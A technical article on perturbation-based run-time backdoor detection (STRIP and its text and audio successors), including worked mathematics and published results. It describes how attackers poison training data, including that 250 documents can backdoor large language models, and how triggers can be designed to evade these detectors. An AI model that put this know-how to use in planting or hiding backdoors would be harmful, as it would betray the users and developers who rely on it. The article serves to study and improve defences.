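# Perturbation-based backdoor detection for text and audio models

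## Backdoors, run-time detection and the method first built for images

Perturbation-based backdoor detection checks whether an input to a machine-learning model contains a secret signal that an attacker has trained the model to react to. The defender makes many altered copies of the input, runs the model on each and looks at how the predictions change. Researchers built the method for image classifiers in 2019 and have since adapted it for text and speech models.

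A backdoor, often called a Trojan, is behaviour that an attacker hides in a model during training and that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. The trigger may be a small square in the corner of a picture, a word, a sentence or a sound. On all other inputs, called "clean" inputs, the backdoored model does about as well as a model without a backdoor, so an ordinary accuracy test does not expose it. An attacker usually wants a classifier to assign all triggered inputs to one particular class, the target label. The survey *Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) defines the attack success rate as the share of triggered inputs to which the backdoored model gives that label.

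### How an attacker plants a backdoor

The most common way to plant a backdoor is to poison the training data. The attacker adds the trigger to a small number of training examples and changes their labels to the target label. A model trained on the resulting data learns the real task from the clean examples and learns from the poisoned ones to output the target label whenever the trigger is present.

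In *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method*, Gao, Kim and colleagues (2019) trained a backdoored model to classify movie reviews as positive or negative. The trigger was seven words, including "jerky", "radiant" and "tents", each at its own fixed position in a 100-word review. They poisoned 600 of the 25,000 training reviews. The backdoored model classified 85.02% of clean reviews correctly, compared with 84.72% for a model without the backdoor, and it gave the target label to 100% of triggered reviews.

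The same group planted a backdoor in a model that recognises spoken digits. The trigger was a stretch of random noise that a listener would take for background sound, and the group added it to 1,000 of 20,827 recordings. The attack succeeded on 98.36% of recordings with the trigger, again with no loss of accuracy on clean ones.

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a large language model with surprisingly few poisoned documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, but 100 were not. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

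An attacker can also supply a model that is already trained. Li and colleagues distinguish users who train on someone else's data, users who hand the training to an outside platform, and users who adopt a model that someone else has trained. With each step in that order, the attacker has more control and the defender less. An attacker who controls the model file can plant a backdoor without touching any data. In one attack they describe, this was done to an image classifier by flipping 84 bits out of the 88 million that stored its weights. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also describes a published general-purpose model whose backdoor passes to the models that other people build from it.

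### Inspecting the model or checking its inputs

A defender can examine a suspect model before deploying it, or check each input while the model is running. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) call these offline and online defences.

TrojAI, a multi-year programme of the US intelligence community's research agency IARPA, focused mainly on offline inspection. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main techniques. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast but much less effective on large models. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model to reconstruct a pattern that would set off the backdoor. It was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, but it requires a lot of computation. The report concludes that the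 traditional methods are not feasible for large language models, because there are too many possible text inputs and triggers can be too subtle. It advises organisations to combine several safeguards, including run-time filtering.

Run-time detection has one advantage over inspecting the model: an inspector must search for a trigger that could be almost anything, whereas a run-time detector receives the trigger when the attacker uses it. Le, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TED++*, compare this kind of detector to a firewall. However, the backdoor stays in the model, and checking every input adds delay and causes false alarms.

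A run-time defender usually does not know whether the model has a backdoor, what the trigger looks like or which label the attacker wants, and has no triggered examples to learn from. The defender does have a modest set of clean inputs and can query the model. Some defenders see the probability that the model assigns to each class. Others have hard-label access, meaning that they see only the predicted class. *STEP* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a paper on detecting backdoors in speech models, describes hard-label access as the normal condition with commercial prediction services.

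### STRIP step by step

The later text and audio detectors descend from STRIP, short for "strong intentional perturbation" (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019). A backdoor is useful to an attacker because its trigger works on any image. STRIP builds on this property, since such a trigger should also keep working when the defender perturbs the image.

1. Make N copies of the image.
2. Draw N clean images at random from the held-out set and superimpose a different one on each copy, as a weighted average of the two pictures pixel by pixel.
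3. Run the model on the N blends and record the class probabilities for each.
4. Compute from these probabilities a single number, the entropy score.
5. Flag the image as triggered if the score is at or below a threshold.

Gao and colleagues illustrate this with handwritten digits. They blended a clean 8 with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7, and the model's predictions varied from blend to blend. When they stamped the trigger, a small square, on the same 8 and blended it with the same four digits, the model predicted 7, the target label, every time.

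Entropy is a measure of uncertainty. For the n-th blended copy, let y_i be the probability that the model gives to class i. The entropy of that copy's prediction, summed over all the classes, is

H_n = −Σ y_i log₂ y_i

and the entropy score of the input is the average over the N copies:

H = (1/N) Σ H_n

Entropy is measured in bits. A prediction split evenly between two classes has an entropy of 1 bit, and one that puts 99% on one class and 1% on another has about 0.08 bits. With ten classes the maximum is log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits. A triggered input should score near zero, since the model still assigns high probability to the target label each time the input is blended.

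The method is usually described, as Gao and colleagues describe it, in terms of the randomness of the predicted classes, but the formula averages the model's uncertainty on each copy separately and does not compare predictions between copies. A model that assigned probability 1 to "3" on one blend and probability 1 to "8" on the next would score zero, although its predictions disagree. The method therefore works on clean pictures because blending makes the model's individual predictions uncertain, and measuring that uncertainty requires the class probabilities. Under hard-label access, a defender has to count label changes instead.

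### Error rates and the threshold

The false rejection rate (FRR) of such a detector is the share of clean inputs that it flags, and the false acceptance rate (FAR) is the share of triggered inputs that it lets through. Later papers often count "triggered" as the positive result, so the FRR is the false-positive rate and the FAR is one minus the true-positive rate. If a detector flags 20 of 2,000 clean inputs and misses 37 of 2,000 triggered ones, its FRR is 1%, its FAR is 1.85% and its true-positive rate is 98.15%.

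The defender has no triggered inputs to use in choosing a threshold, so Gao and colleagues fix the FRR in advance. They compute the entropy scores of clean held-out images, assume the scores are normally distributed, and set the threshold at the percentile that gives the chosen FRR. In one test on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the clean scores had a mean of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.30. The lowest 1% of a normal distribution with these values lies below about 0.97 − 2.33 × 0.30 = 0.27, and the threshold they report is 0.28. In the multi-domain follow-up, Gao and colleagues stopped assuming a normal distribution and sorted the clean scores instead, so with 2,000 clean inputs and an FRR of 1%, the threshold is the 20th lowest score.

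The defender controls only the FRR. The FAR depends on an attack they have not seen, so they can measure it only in experiments where they carry out the attack themselves. A higher threshold catches more triggered inputs but also rejects more clean ones.

Both error rates change with the threshold, so researchers also use measures that do not depend on a single setting. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen triggered input as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. It is 100% for perfect separation and 50% for guessing; a figure well below 50% means that the detector tends to rate clean inputs as more suspicious. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where FAR and FRR are equal, so lower is better. Computing either measure requires known triggered inputs, so researchers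 use them to compare detectors in the laboratory.

### Results on images and the assumption behind them

In the original tests, Gao and colleagues ran STRIP on handwritten digits (MNIST), CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs (GTSRB), with 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images in each test and N = 100. At an FRR of 1%, the FAR was zero in four of the five combinations of dataset and trigger, and 1.85% for the small square on handwritten digits. The paper's text gives an FAR below 1% for every case study, but according to its own table this is true only as an average. On the traffic signs, ten blends per image separated clean from triggered images as well as a hundred did.

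STRIP became a standard point of comparison. Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that it was the second most popular baseline. It has done much less well in retests on images. Le and colleagues tested it against nine attacks and measured an average AUROC of 0.69 on CIFAR-10 and 0.77 on the traffic signs. *NCCR* (2025), a paper on the robustness of neural networks, gives STRIP a detection score of 0.99 on CIFAR-10 when the trigger is a patch and 0.74 when it is a faintly blended pattern. For the same patch attack on the same dataset, however, Le and colleagues measured an AUROC of only 0.64. The two studies used different networks, and their implementations may have differed, so no single figure for STRIP on images is very reliable.

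Some of STRIP's failures arise because it assumes an input-agnostic trigger, one that works on any input, and an attack that nearly always succeeds. Some attackers train a backdoor to respond only when the trigger appears on certain classes, such as animals but not ships. Blending a ship into a triggered picture of an animal may then switch the backdoor off, so that the picture behaves like a clean one. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that STRIP is not effective against such backdoors. In tests by Le and colleagues, the two attacks of this type reduced STRIP's performance to roughly chance, with AUROCs between 0.43 and 0.51.

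The success rate matters for a similar reason. A trigger that sometimes fails on an undisturbed picture will fail more often on a blended one. When Gao and colleagues tested STRIP on their own traffic-sign models, which had success rates of 100%, there were no false acceptances. On a publicly available backdoored traffic-sign model with a success rate of 97.44%, the FAR was 7.30% at an FRR of 3%.

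An attacker who knows about the method can also train against it. To test this, Gao and colleagues blended triggered images with clean ones, gave the blends random labels and added them to the training data, so that the model's predictions would be uncertain on the blends STRIP produces. The entropy scores of clean and triggered inputs then overlapped, while the attack still succeeded 99.95% of the time. They argued that a defender would notice the manipulation when setting the threshold, because clean inputs now scored above 3.0 bits, close to the ten-class maximum. This is a reasonable reply to the attack they tested, but it is less convincing against an attacker who keeps the clean scores looking normal.

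### Words cannot be blended, and sound has other triggers

When two photographs are superimposed, both remain partly visible, but two sentences can't be blended this way. A text model receives each word, or piece of a word, as a number in a vocabulary list. If 412 stands for "river" and 9,030 for "unpaid", their average, 4,721, stands for whatever word has that number. Inside the model the words become vectors, which can be averaged, but a defender who can only send queries can't input the result. Gao and colleagues suggested in the original paper that random words could be replaced instead, and their follow-up did so. Unlike a blended pixel, which keeps part of its old value, a replaced word is lost entirely, and it may have been the trigger.

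Audio can be mixed without this difficulty, because adding two recordings gives what a microphone would pick up if both played at once, and a noise trigger remains audible in the sum. But Wang and colleagues list attacks in which the trigger is not an added sound but the echo of a particular room, a change of musical style or an emotional tone of voice, each of which alters the whole recording. When the defender mixes in a clean voice without that echo or tone, the mixture is only partly transformed, and the backdoor may no longer respond to it. If it doesn't, the model's predictions vary as they would for a clean recording, and STRIP lets the input through.

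## Theory: what perturbing words and sound should reveal

Perturbation-based detection works only if altering a triggered input affects the model's output differently than altering a clean one. For images, the argument for this difference was informal. A trigger that works on any picture should also work on a blend of two pictures. For text, the argument is based on how an attacker trains the model. It covers changes to the words around the trigger, but many perturbations of text and sound also damage the trigger itself.

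### Backdoor training as adversarial training

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *RAP*, start from the quantity that the attacker minimises during training. Let x be a text, y its correct label, t\* the trigger and y_T the target label. The prediction of a model with weights θ is f(x; θ), and the loss L measures how far a prediction is from the desired label. The attacker looks for the weights that minimise

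E[L(f(x; θ), y)] + λ E[L(f(t\* + x; θ), y_T)]

where E is an average over texts and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term is small when the model labels clean texts correctly, and the second when it gives the target label to texts containing the trigger.

The attacker wants the trigger to work on every text, so Yang and colleagues replace the second average with the worst case:

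E[L(f(x; θ), y)] + λ max L(f(t\* + x; θ), y_T)

This resembles adversarial training, a standard way to make a model robust. For each training example, the developer searches for the small change Δx that raises the loss most, and trains the model to give the correct label anyway:

E[L(f(x; θ), y)] + λ E[max L(f(x + Δx; θ), y)], with ‖Δx‖ ≤ ε

In the attacker's version, the trigger takes the place of the training example, and the surrounding text takes the place of the perturbation. This perturbation can be large, even an entire review from the opposite class. Yang and colleagues conclude that backdoor training makes the trigger extremely robust to changes in the surrounding text.

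The step from the average to the worst case is exact only for a perfect attack, where the loss is zero on every text. Ordinary training lowers the average loss but may leave some texts on which the trigger fails. The argument also assumes a fixed trigger. Yang and colleagues reply that t\* could also stand for one trigger drawn from a varied set. This reply is reasonable if each trigger would also work in other texts, but not if the attacker has tied each one to a particular text.

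To test the idea, they took two backdoored models that classify Amazon reviews, with "cf" as the trigger and "positive" as the target label. They put the trigger into 200-word texts that were not reviews. The attack succeeded 99.56% of the time on one model and 99.98% on the other when the texts were made of random words. The rates were 99.84% and 99.99% when the texts were made of sentences from Wikipedia.

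The trigger evidently works without sensible text around it. But the reported rates cover only texts that contain the trigger, so they do not show how often the models would have classified the same random words as positive without it. More importantly, the trigger was always intact. It is also intact in every term of the attacker's objective, so the objective does not determine how the model responds to a partial trigger.

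The argument implies only that the trigger becomes more robust than ordinary content, so clean inputs may still be hard to disturb. Yang and colleagues point out that an attacker could narrow this gap in robustness by applying adversarial training to the clean examples as well.

### When a trigger survives word replacement

In the text version of STRIP, Gao and colleagues replace 70% of the words in each copy with words from other texts. Suppose the defender replaces each word with probability r, independently of the others. A one-word trigger then survives in a share 1 − r of the copies, or 30% when r is 0.7. If the trigger has m words, at least one of them survives in a share

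1 − r^m

of the copies. For the seven-word trigger in Gao and colleagues' movie-review model this is 1 − 0.7⁷, or about 92%. For the ten-word trigger that Gao and colleagues used in a second model, which sorts consumer complaints into ten classes, it is about 97%. All seven words survive together in only 0.3⁷ of the copies, about one in 4,600.

| Share of words replaced | One-word trigger survives | At least one of seven words survives | At least four of seven survive | All seven survive |
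|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 70% |
| 40% | 60% | 99.8% | 71% | 3% |
| 70% | 30% | 92% | 13% | 0.02% |

The 92% figure is useful to a defender only if one remaining word is enough to activate the backdoor. If activation requires four of the seven words, the figure falls to 13%.

How much of a trigger a model needs has to be tested. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models*, trained a movie-review model with a 14-word trigger sentence about seeing the film with friends at a nearby cinema. The full sentence succeeded on 96% of reviews. An eight-word part that mentioned the friends but not the cinema succeeded on 94%, and the seven words "I have watched this movie last weekend" succeeded on 93%. A nine-word part that mentioned the cinema but neither the friends nor the weekend succeeded on only 40%. Success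 therefore depends on which words survive, and their number is a poor guide to whether the trigger will work. The parts tested were readable phrases, and the scattered words left by random replacement may work less well.

An attacker can choose how much of the trigger must be present to activate the backdoor. In the same paper, Yang and colleagues chose three trigger words and added training examples that contained only two of them and kept their correct labels. The complete trigger still worked on 95.66% of movie reviews, while incomplete versions activated the backdoor in about 8% of cases, compared with 64% for the ordinary sentence trigger. They wanted to keep innocent users from activating the backdoor by accident, but the change also makes it harder to detect by word replacement. When 70% of words are replaced, all three trigger words survive in only 0.3³, or 2.7%, of the copies.

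If the defender replaces only 5% of the words, a one-word trigger survives in 95% of copies, but a clean review also keeps most of its meaning and its label, so clean and triggered reviews become hard to tell apart. The rate has to be high enough to disturb clean texts but low enough to spare the trigger, and the best rate varies with the length of the text, the task and the attack. When Yang and colleagues tuned STRIP separately for each attack and dataset, the best rate ranged from 5% to 70%. It was 40% for one-word triggers in movie reviews and 5% for a trigger sentence in the same reviews. They could tune the rate because they had carried out the attacks themselves, whereas a defender who has never seen the trigger has to guess it.

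### From survival to the entropy score

The entropy score averages over all the copies, including those in which the trigger has gone. Suppose that a copy scores 0.02 bits when the trigger survives and 0.8 bits when it does not. These values are invented, but plausible for a task with two classes. If the trigger survives in a share s of the copies, the expected score is

H = 0.02s + 0.8(1 − s)

At 95% survival this gives 0.06 bits, which is far below a typical clean score of 0.8. At 30% survival it gives 0.57 bits.

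Whether 0.57 is low enough to be flagged depends on how much the clean scores vary. If they follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.15, a false rejection rate of 1% puts the threshold at 0.8 − 2.33 × 0.15, or about 0.45 bits. The triggered input scores above this and passes as clean. To be caught, its trigger would have to survive in at least 45% of the copies. Making more copies would not help much, because it would make the estimate of the score more precise without lowering the score itself.

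The number of classes also limits how far apart the entropies of triggered and clean inputs can be. A triggered input scores near zero regardless of the number of classes, but the maximum entropy is 1 bit with two classes and 3.32 bits with ten. If a model gives 90% to one of two classes, the entropy is 0.47 bits. With ten classes, it is 0.79 bits if the remaining 10% is spread evenly over the other nine.

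Chance agreement is also a problem when there are few classes. When a defender fills a negative review with words from randomly chosen reviews, about half of those reviews are negative too, and their words support the original label. With ten classes of equal size, only a tenth of the borrowed texts would share the original label. Gao and colleagues therefore drew the replacement words for movie reviews only from the class opposite to the one the model had predicted. At a false rejection rate of 3%, this raised the threshold from 0.18 to 0.29 bits because the model's predictions for the lowest-scoring clean reviews became more uncertain. The corresponding threshold for the ten-class complaints, without this change, was 0.59 bits.

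### Uncertain predictions and changing predictions

STRIP's score does not compare predictions between copies. One that does would first average the probabilities over the copies and then compute the entropy once. If ȳ_i is the average probability of class i over the N copies, this entropy of the mean is

H_mean = −Σ ȳ_i log₂ ȳ_i

It is never lower than the mean of the entropies, and the difference between them shows how much the predictions disagree.

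| Predictions over the copies | Mean of the entropies | Entropy of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Certain of class A every time | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Evenly split between A and B every time | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Certain of A on half the copies, certain of B on the other half | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Certain of A on 95% of copies, certain of B on 5% | 0 bits | 0.29 bits |
| Certain of A on 30% of copies, certain of B on 70% | 0 bits | 0.88 bits |

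The third row could describe a clean review whose label changes with every other set of borrowed words. STRIP would flag it, but a test based on the entropy of the mean would classify it as clean.

The alternative, the entropy of the mean, also has a weakness. The last row could describe an input with a one-word trigger under 70% replacement, where A is the target label and B is the label the model gives once the trigger is gone. STRIP's score would flag this input, but only because the model is overconfident. The entropy of the mean would be close to that of clean inputs. A defender with hard-label access, who can only count label changes, has much the same problem.

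Which score is better therefore depends on how confident the model remains when its input is scrambled. Some models' individual predictions stay near certainty, and a high ceiling then does not help. The spoken-digit experiments by Gao and colleagues had ten classes, so the ceiling was again 3.32 bits, but a false rejection rate of 3% required a threshold of only 0.066 bits for one network and 0.036 for another. This means that 3% of clean recordings scored below these thresholds even with a second recording mixed in.

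### Mixing two recordings

A digital recording is a list of numbers that trace the pressure of a sound wave, so a defender can combine two recordings by adding the lists. Wang and colleagues write the mixture of an input x with a random clean recording x_rand as

a·x + (1 − a)·x_rand

where a is between 0 and 1. The closer a is to zero, the less of the original remains. Gao and colleagues simply add the two recordings, which gives the same sound as a = 0.5 at twice the amplitude. For many speech models the difference is irrelevant, because they rescale each recording to a standard level first.

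An additive trigger, such as a steady tone or a background noise, is a sound t that the attacker adds to the speech u. The mixture is then

a·u + a·t + (1 − a)·x_rand

and it contains the complete trigger at a lower volume. If the two recordings are equally loud and unrelated, mixing them half and half doubles the power of the other sounds relative to the trigger. At a = 0.3, the trigger's relative power falls to about 16% of what it was. Word replacement either keeps a trigger word or removes it, whereas mixing weakens an additive trigger gradually, and a model that responds strongly to the trigger should tolerate a good deal of this.

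A localised trigger occupies only part of the recording, such as 300 milliseconds out of a second. It also remains in the mixture when a second recording is added, but its effect should depend more on what that recording contains. If the second speaker pauses while the trigger plays, the trigger is as clear as before, but loud speech may drown it out. Localised triggers are the only kind a defender can hope to remove by silencing a short stretch of sound because, as Wang and colleagues note, masking one segment of a trigger that runs through the whole recording leaves the rest in place.

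Whole-signal triggers, such as an emotional tone of voice or a musical effect, have no separate sound t to preserve. The model learned to react to recordings changed throughout, so its response to a partly changed mixture is hard to predict.

For a room-acoustic trigger, the mismatch can be written out exactly. A room adds many delayed and weakened copies of a sound to the original. Engineers describe their pattern by the room impulse response h, which is what a microphone would record after a single sharp click. The effect on speech x is a convolution, written h∗x:

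(h∗x)[n] = Σ h[k] x[n − k]

Each value of the result is a sum of present and past values of x, weighted by h. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Devil in the Room*, use h itself as the trigger, so that an attacker activates the backdoor just by speaking in the right room. When a defender mixes such a recording with a clean one, the result is

a·(h∗x) + (1 − a)·x_rand

The mixture has the trigger's echo on only one voice, and the smaller a is, the less of the sound carries the echo. If both people had spoken in that room, the second term would be (1 − a)·(h∗x_rand). Chen and colleagues poison recordings from a single source class, so a mixture may also fail to activate the backdoor because it no longer sounds like that class.

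Rooms also affect triggers that have nothing to do with echo. If an attacker plays a recording T(x), with an additive trigger in it, through a loudspeaker, the microphone receives

h∗T(x) + n

where n is the noise in the room. Chen and colleagues argue that this distortion breaks the link between the trigger and the backdoor. It should do so more for some triggers than for others. The echo of a steady tone is a tone of the same frequency, with only its loudness and phase changed, while a short noise with a precise waveform becomes smeared over time.

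### Over-robustness and fragility

Wang and colleagues distinguish perturbations that destroy a recording's content, such as mixing in another voice, from those that leave it intact, such as mild noise, filtering or a small change of speed. They expect a triggered input to keep its label under destructive changes that would alter a clean input's label (over-robustness), and to lose its label under mild changes that would not (fragility).

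The same input can be both over-robust and fragile, depending on whether a perturbation leaves the trigger intact. Suppose a negative review contains the trigger "cf", so the model labels it positive. If the defender adds "It was terrible!", the label should stay positive, although the same words would lower the model's confidence in a clean positive review. The RAP detector looks for this over-robustness by adding a word instead of replacing any. The fragility appears if the defender instead deletes "cf", because the label switches back to negative even though the meaning of the review is unchanged.

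The comparison can be put in numbers. Let s be the share of altered copies in which the trigger still works, and let q be the share of the other copies to which the model happens to give the target label anyway. A triggered input then keeps its label in a share

s + (1 − s)q

of the copies. Let c be the corresponding share for a clean input. The triggered input is over-robust if its share is higher than c, and fragile if it is lower.

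Suppose q is 0.1. Under heavy mixing, a clean recording might keep its label in 40% of copies while a tone trigger still works in 95%, so the triggered recording keeps its label in about 96%. Under mild filtering, the clean recording might keep its label 95% of the time while the trigger works only half the time, so the triggered recording keeps its label 55% of the time. If a room-acoustic trigger works in a third of the heavily mixed copies, the triggered recording keeps its label 40% of the time, as often as the clean one. A detector that counts label changes under mixing would do no better than chance in that case.

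A detector that treats stable predictions as suspicious can do worse than chance. If the perturbation destroys the trigger more readily than it disturbs clean speech, the detector will rate clean inputs as more suspicious than triggered ones, and its AUROC will fall below 50%. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tell in advance whether triggered inputs will be more or less stable than clean ones, so the STEP detector checks for both.

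There is some evidence that earlier attacks are fragile. Wang and colleagues write that basic signal processing can weaken the mathematically optimised trigger in TrojanModel, an attack on speech recognition, and that Chen and colleagues' room trigger stops working when the acoustics change. The room trigger's failure follows from the mathematics. If the defender adds the echo of another room, g, to a triggered recording, h∗x, the result is g∗(h∗x) = (g∗h)∗x. The combined response g∗h generally differs from the h the attacker used in training.

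But not every audio trigger is fragile in this sense. *You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd and colleagues, October 2026) describes a backdoor in speech-recognition models that reacts to one person's natural voice, so nobody has to add a sound or alter the recording. With OpenAI's Whisper-medium model, the attack worked on 90.2% of the target speaker's recordings, and Krčo and colleagues report that it also carries over to recordings with common acoustic degradations. That makes sense, because a voice usually remains recognisable in a poor recording. Changing the voice itself should disrupt the trigger more, and voice anonymisation, which disguises the speaker, did make the backdoor fire less often. However, an attacker who had prepared for anonymisation was able to get around it.

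This trigger also casts doubt on an argument by Wang and colleagues about attackers who know of their method. They argue that a trigger must be present throughout the signal to withstand mild distortion, and that such a trigger tends to dominate in mixtures, where over-robustness would expose it. A speaker's voice is present throughout the signal, and as a trigger it withstands common degradations. But when a defender mixes in a second speaker, it isn't obvious that the first voice will dominate. If it doesn't, the recording could look normal under both kinds of perturbation.

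## The first experiments on text and speech classifiers

In 2019 Gao and colleagues ran the first experiments applying STRIP to text and speech. They kept the entropy score and changed only the perturbation. They called the extended method STRIP-ViTA, for vision, text and audio.

STRIP-ViTA was meant for customers who pay an outside company to train a model. According to the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), this arrangement gives the attacker the most control over the trigger and the highest success rates. Customers usually outsource training because they lack the expertise or computing power, which also makes it hard for them to defend against an attack, but STRIP-ViTA requires little of either. Few alternatives existed for text and audio at the time. The survey also reviews methods that suppress a backdoor without first detecting it, and all but one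 of these work only on images.

Gao and colleagues acted as the attacker, with control of both the data and the training. They aimed for an attack success rate above 95% and tested the detector on 2,000 triggered inputs, with 100 perturbed copies of each.

### Replacing words

To make one perturbed copy of a text, Gao and colleagues proceed as follows.

1. Draw a text at random from the held-out clean set.
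2. Rank its words by their TF-IDF scores.
3. Take the top m words, where m is 70% of the length of the input.
4. Put them in place of m randomly chosen words in the copy.

They draw a new text for every copy, so the borrowed words differ each time.

TF-IDF, short for "term frequency–inverse document frequency", is an old measure from search engines of how distinctive a word is of a particular text. In its simplest form, the score of a word is

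(times it occurs in the text ÷ words in the text) × log₁₀(number of texts ÷ number of texts that contain it)

Suppose that the defender holds 1,000 clean reviews and draws one that is 100 words long. Some of its words might score like this:

| Word | Occurrences in this review | Reviews that contain it | TF-IDF score |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 6 | 1,000 | 0 |
| film | 3 | 600 | 0.007 |
| dull | 2 | 50 | 0.026 |
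| submarine | 2 | 4 | 0.048 |

The word "the" scores zero because it occurs in every review. Moving it into another review would hardly affect the prediction, so the ranking excludes such words to make the perturbation stronger.

The ranking suits sorting complaints by financial product better than judging film reviews. In a review, it places "submarine" above "dull", although only "dull" reveals whether the reviewer liked the film. In a complaint, a distinctive word such as "mortgage" is often the evidence the model uses. The ranking may also have little effect at such a high replacement rate. A 100-word review may contain little more than 70 different words, so taking the top 70 mostly means leaving out the most common ones. Gao and colleagues did not compare the ranking with a random choice of words, so its contribution is unknown.

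Replacing words, unlike deleting or inserting them, leaves the remaining words in their original positions. This was an advantage in these experiments because the trigger words had fixed positions. If the defender had deleted 70% of the words, a surviving trigger word in 80th place would have moved to around 24th, where the model had not learned to respond to it.

### Drawing words from the opposite class

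For movie reviews, which have two classes, Gao and colleagues took the replacement words only from reviews of the class opposite to the model's prediction. The defender therefore needs to know the class of each held-out review.

This step made clean reviews harder for the model to classify, as the higher threshold mentioned earlier shows. But it also affects triggered reviews, for reasons that have little to do with the trigger's robustness. Suppose that the target label is "positive" and that a triggered review is really negative. The model predicts "positive", so the detector fills the copies with words from negative reviews. The model confidently predicts "positive" for copies in which the trigger still works. Copies that have lost the trigger contain only words from negative reviews, so the model can confidently predict "negative" for them. The entropy is low in both cases, and STRIP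 scores a review without comparing its copies with one another, so the review gets a low score either way. A clean positive review is also filled with words from negative reviews, but they conflict with its own words.

Some of the improvement may therefore come from the agreement between the borrowed words and the review's true content. Gao and colleagues report entropy scores but not the class that the model predicted for each copy, so we can't tell how much of the improvement this agreement explains. This matters to a defender with hard-label access, who sees only the predicted class, because a copy that switches from "positive" to "negative" makes a triggered review look clean.

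### Results on movie reviews and complaints

The movie-review task used the IMDB collection of 50,000 reviews, half for training and half for testing. The second task was to sort complaints about financial products and services. Gao and colleagues reduced the original 18 classes to ten by merging those that overlapped, such as several kinds of credit reporting, and dropping two with too few examples. Each complaint was 150 words long.

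The text experiments used two types of neural network. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) processes a text word by word and updates a running summary. A one-dimensional convolutional network (1D CNN) slides small filters along the text, and each filter responds to a short pattern of neighbouring words. An LSTM was trained on the reviews, and one model of each type was trained on the complaints.

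The movie-review trigger was the seven-word one described earlier. The complaint trigger had ten words, among them "fedloanservicing", "xxxxxthrough", "syncrony" and "comoany". Gao and colleagues used misspellings deliberately to show that an attacker can use any words. Each trigger word had its own position in the complaint, from the 5th to the 147th. In both tasks the trigger made up about 7% of the text. The researchers poisoned 3,000 complaints, or about 3% of the training set, a slightly larger share than for the reviews.

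The table gives the text and speech results. The false rejection rate (FRR) was fixed at 3%, so only the false acceptance rate (FAR) is an experimental result.

| Task and model | Clean accuracy, with backdoor (without) | Attack success rate | FAR at 3% FRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews, LSTM, words from both classes | 85.02% (84.72%) | 100% | 10.3% |
| Movie reviews, LSTM, words from the opposite class | same model | same model | 2.05% |
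| Complaints, LSTM | 78.78% (78.90%) | 99.54% | 3.50% |
| Complaints, 1D CNN | 79.53% (79.57%) | 99.94% | 0.15% |
| Spoken digits, 1D CNN | 86.63% (86.43%) | 98.36% | 3.55% |
| Spoken digits, 2D CNN | 96.58% (96.77%) | 99.43% | 5.45% |

The opposite-class step reduced the number of misses among 2,000 triggered reviews from 206 to 41, the largest effect of any change that Gao and colleagues tested in the text experiments. The step would help less with the complaints, because most randomly drawn texts there already come from another class.

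The complaint results also indicate that a few of the ten trigger words were probably enough to activate the backdoor. When the detector replaces 70% of the words, five or more trigger words survive in only 15% of the copies. If the backdoor had needed five, most copies of a triggered complaint would have behaved like copies of a clean one, and the detector could hardly have caught 96.5% of triggered complaints in one model and 99.85% in the other. It is plausible that a few words were enough, since a word like "xxxxxthrough" never occurs in an ordinary complaint and is a reliable sign of the target label by itself.

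Gao and colleagues conclude that the method is insensitive to the type of network. It worked on both types, but it missed 70 triggered complaints with the LSTM and only 3 with the CNN. They suggest that customers could make detection easier by choosing a CNN. One possible reason for the gap is that a CNN's filters respond to a trigger word directly, whereas an LSTM has to carry the word's effect through all the borrowed words that follow. But they trained only one model of each type with this trigger, so chance differences between training runs could also explain part of the gap.

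Later users of the method have not always kept these settings. OpenBackdoor, a toolkit for research on text backdoors, includes a version of STRIP that by default makes 5 copies instead of 100, replaces 50% of the words instead of 70%, and omits the opposite-class step. With so few copies, the result depends heavily on chance. A one-word trigger should survive in half the copies on average, but there is a 19% chance that it survives in at most one of the five. With 100 copies, it would survive in 40 to 60 of them about 96% of the time. A poor result for "STRIP" on text may therefore reflect a much lighter version than the one Gao and colleagues tested.

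### Adding a second recording

For speech, Gao and colleagues used one-second recordings of people saying the digits zero to nine. They perturbed a recording by adding another one drawn at random from the held-out set.

The audio experiments used two models: a 1D CNN that processes the waveform directly, and a 2D CNN that processes a spectrogram of each recording. A spectrogram is a picture with time along one axis and frequency along the other, in which brighter points mean more energy, so image networks can process it directly. The 2D CNN was considerably more accurate, at about 97% compared with 86% for the 1D CNN.

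The trigger was the random noise described earlier and lasted the whole second. At an FRR of 3%, the FAR was 3.55% for the waveform model and 5.45% for the spectrogram model. Both FARs exclude recordings on which the trigger did not work. Including them would raise the waveform model's FAR to 5.30%.

Gao and colleagues repeatedly describe stronger attacks as easier to detect. Of the two speech models, however, the spectrogram model was the one on which the attack succeeded more often, and detection was no better there. The very low thresholds for speech, especially for the spectrogram model, may explain this. A triggered recording could exceed the threshold and escape detection if the model's predictions were uncertain on only a few of the hundred copies.

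A few uncertain predictions can be enough for a triggered recording to pass as clean. Suppose the spectrogram model splits its prediction evenly between two digits on 4 of 100 perturbed copies and is completely certain on the rest. Each of the 4 adds 1 bit to the total entropy, so the average is 0.04 bits, which is above the model's threshold of 0.036 bits. For the complaint LSTM, whose threshold was 0.59 bits, it would take 60 such copies.

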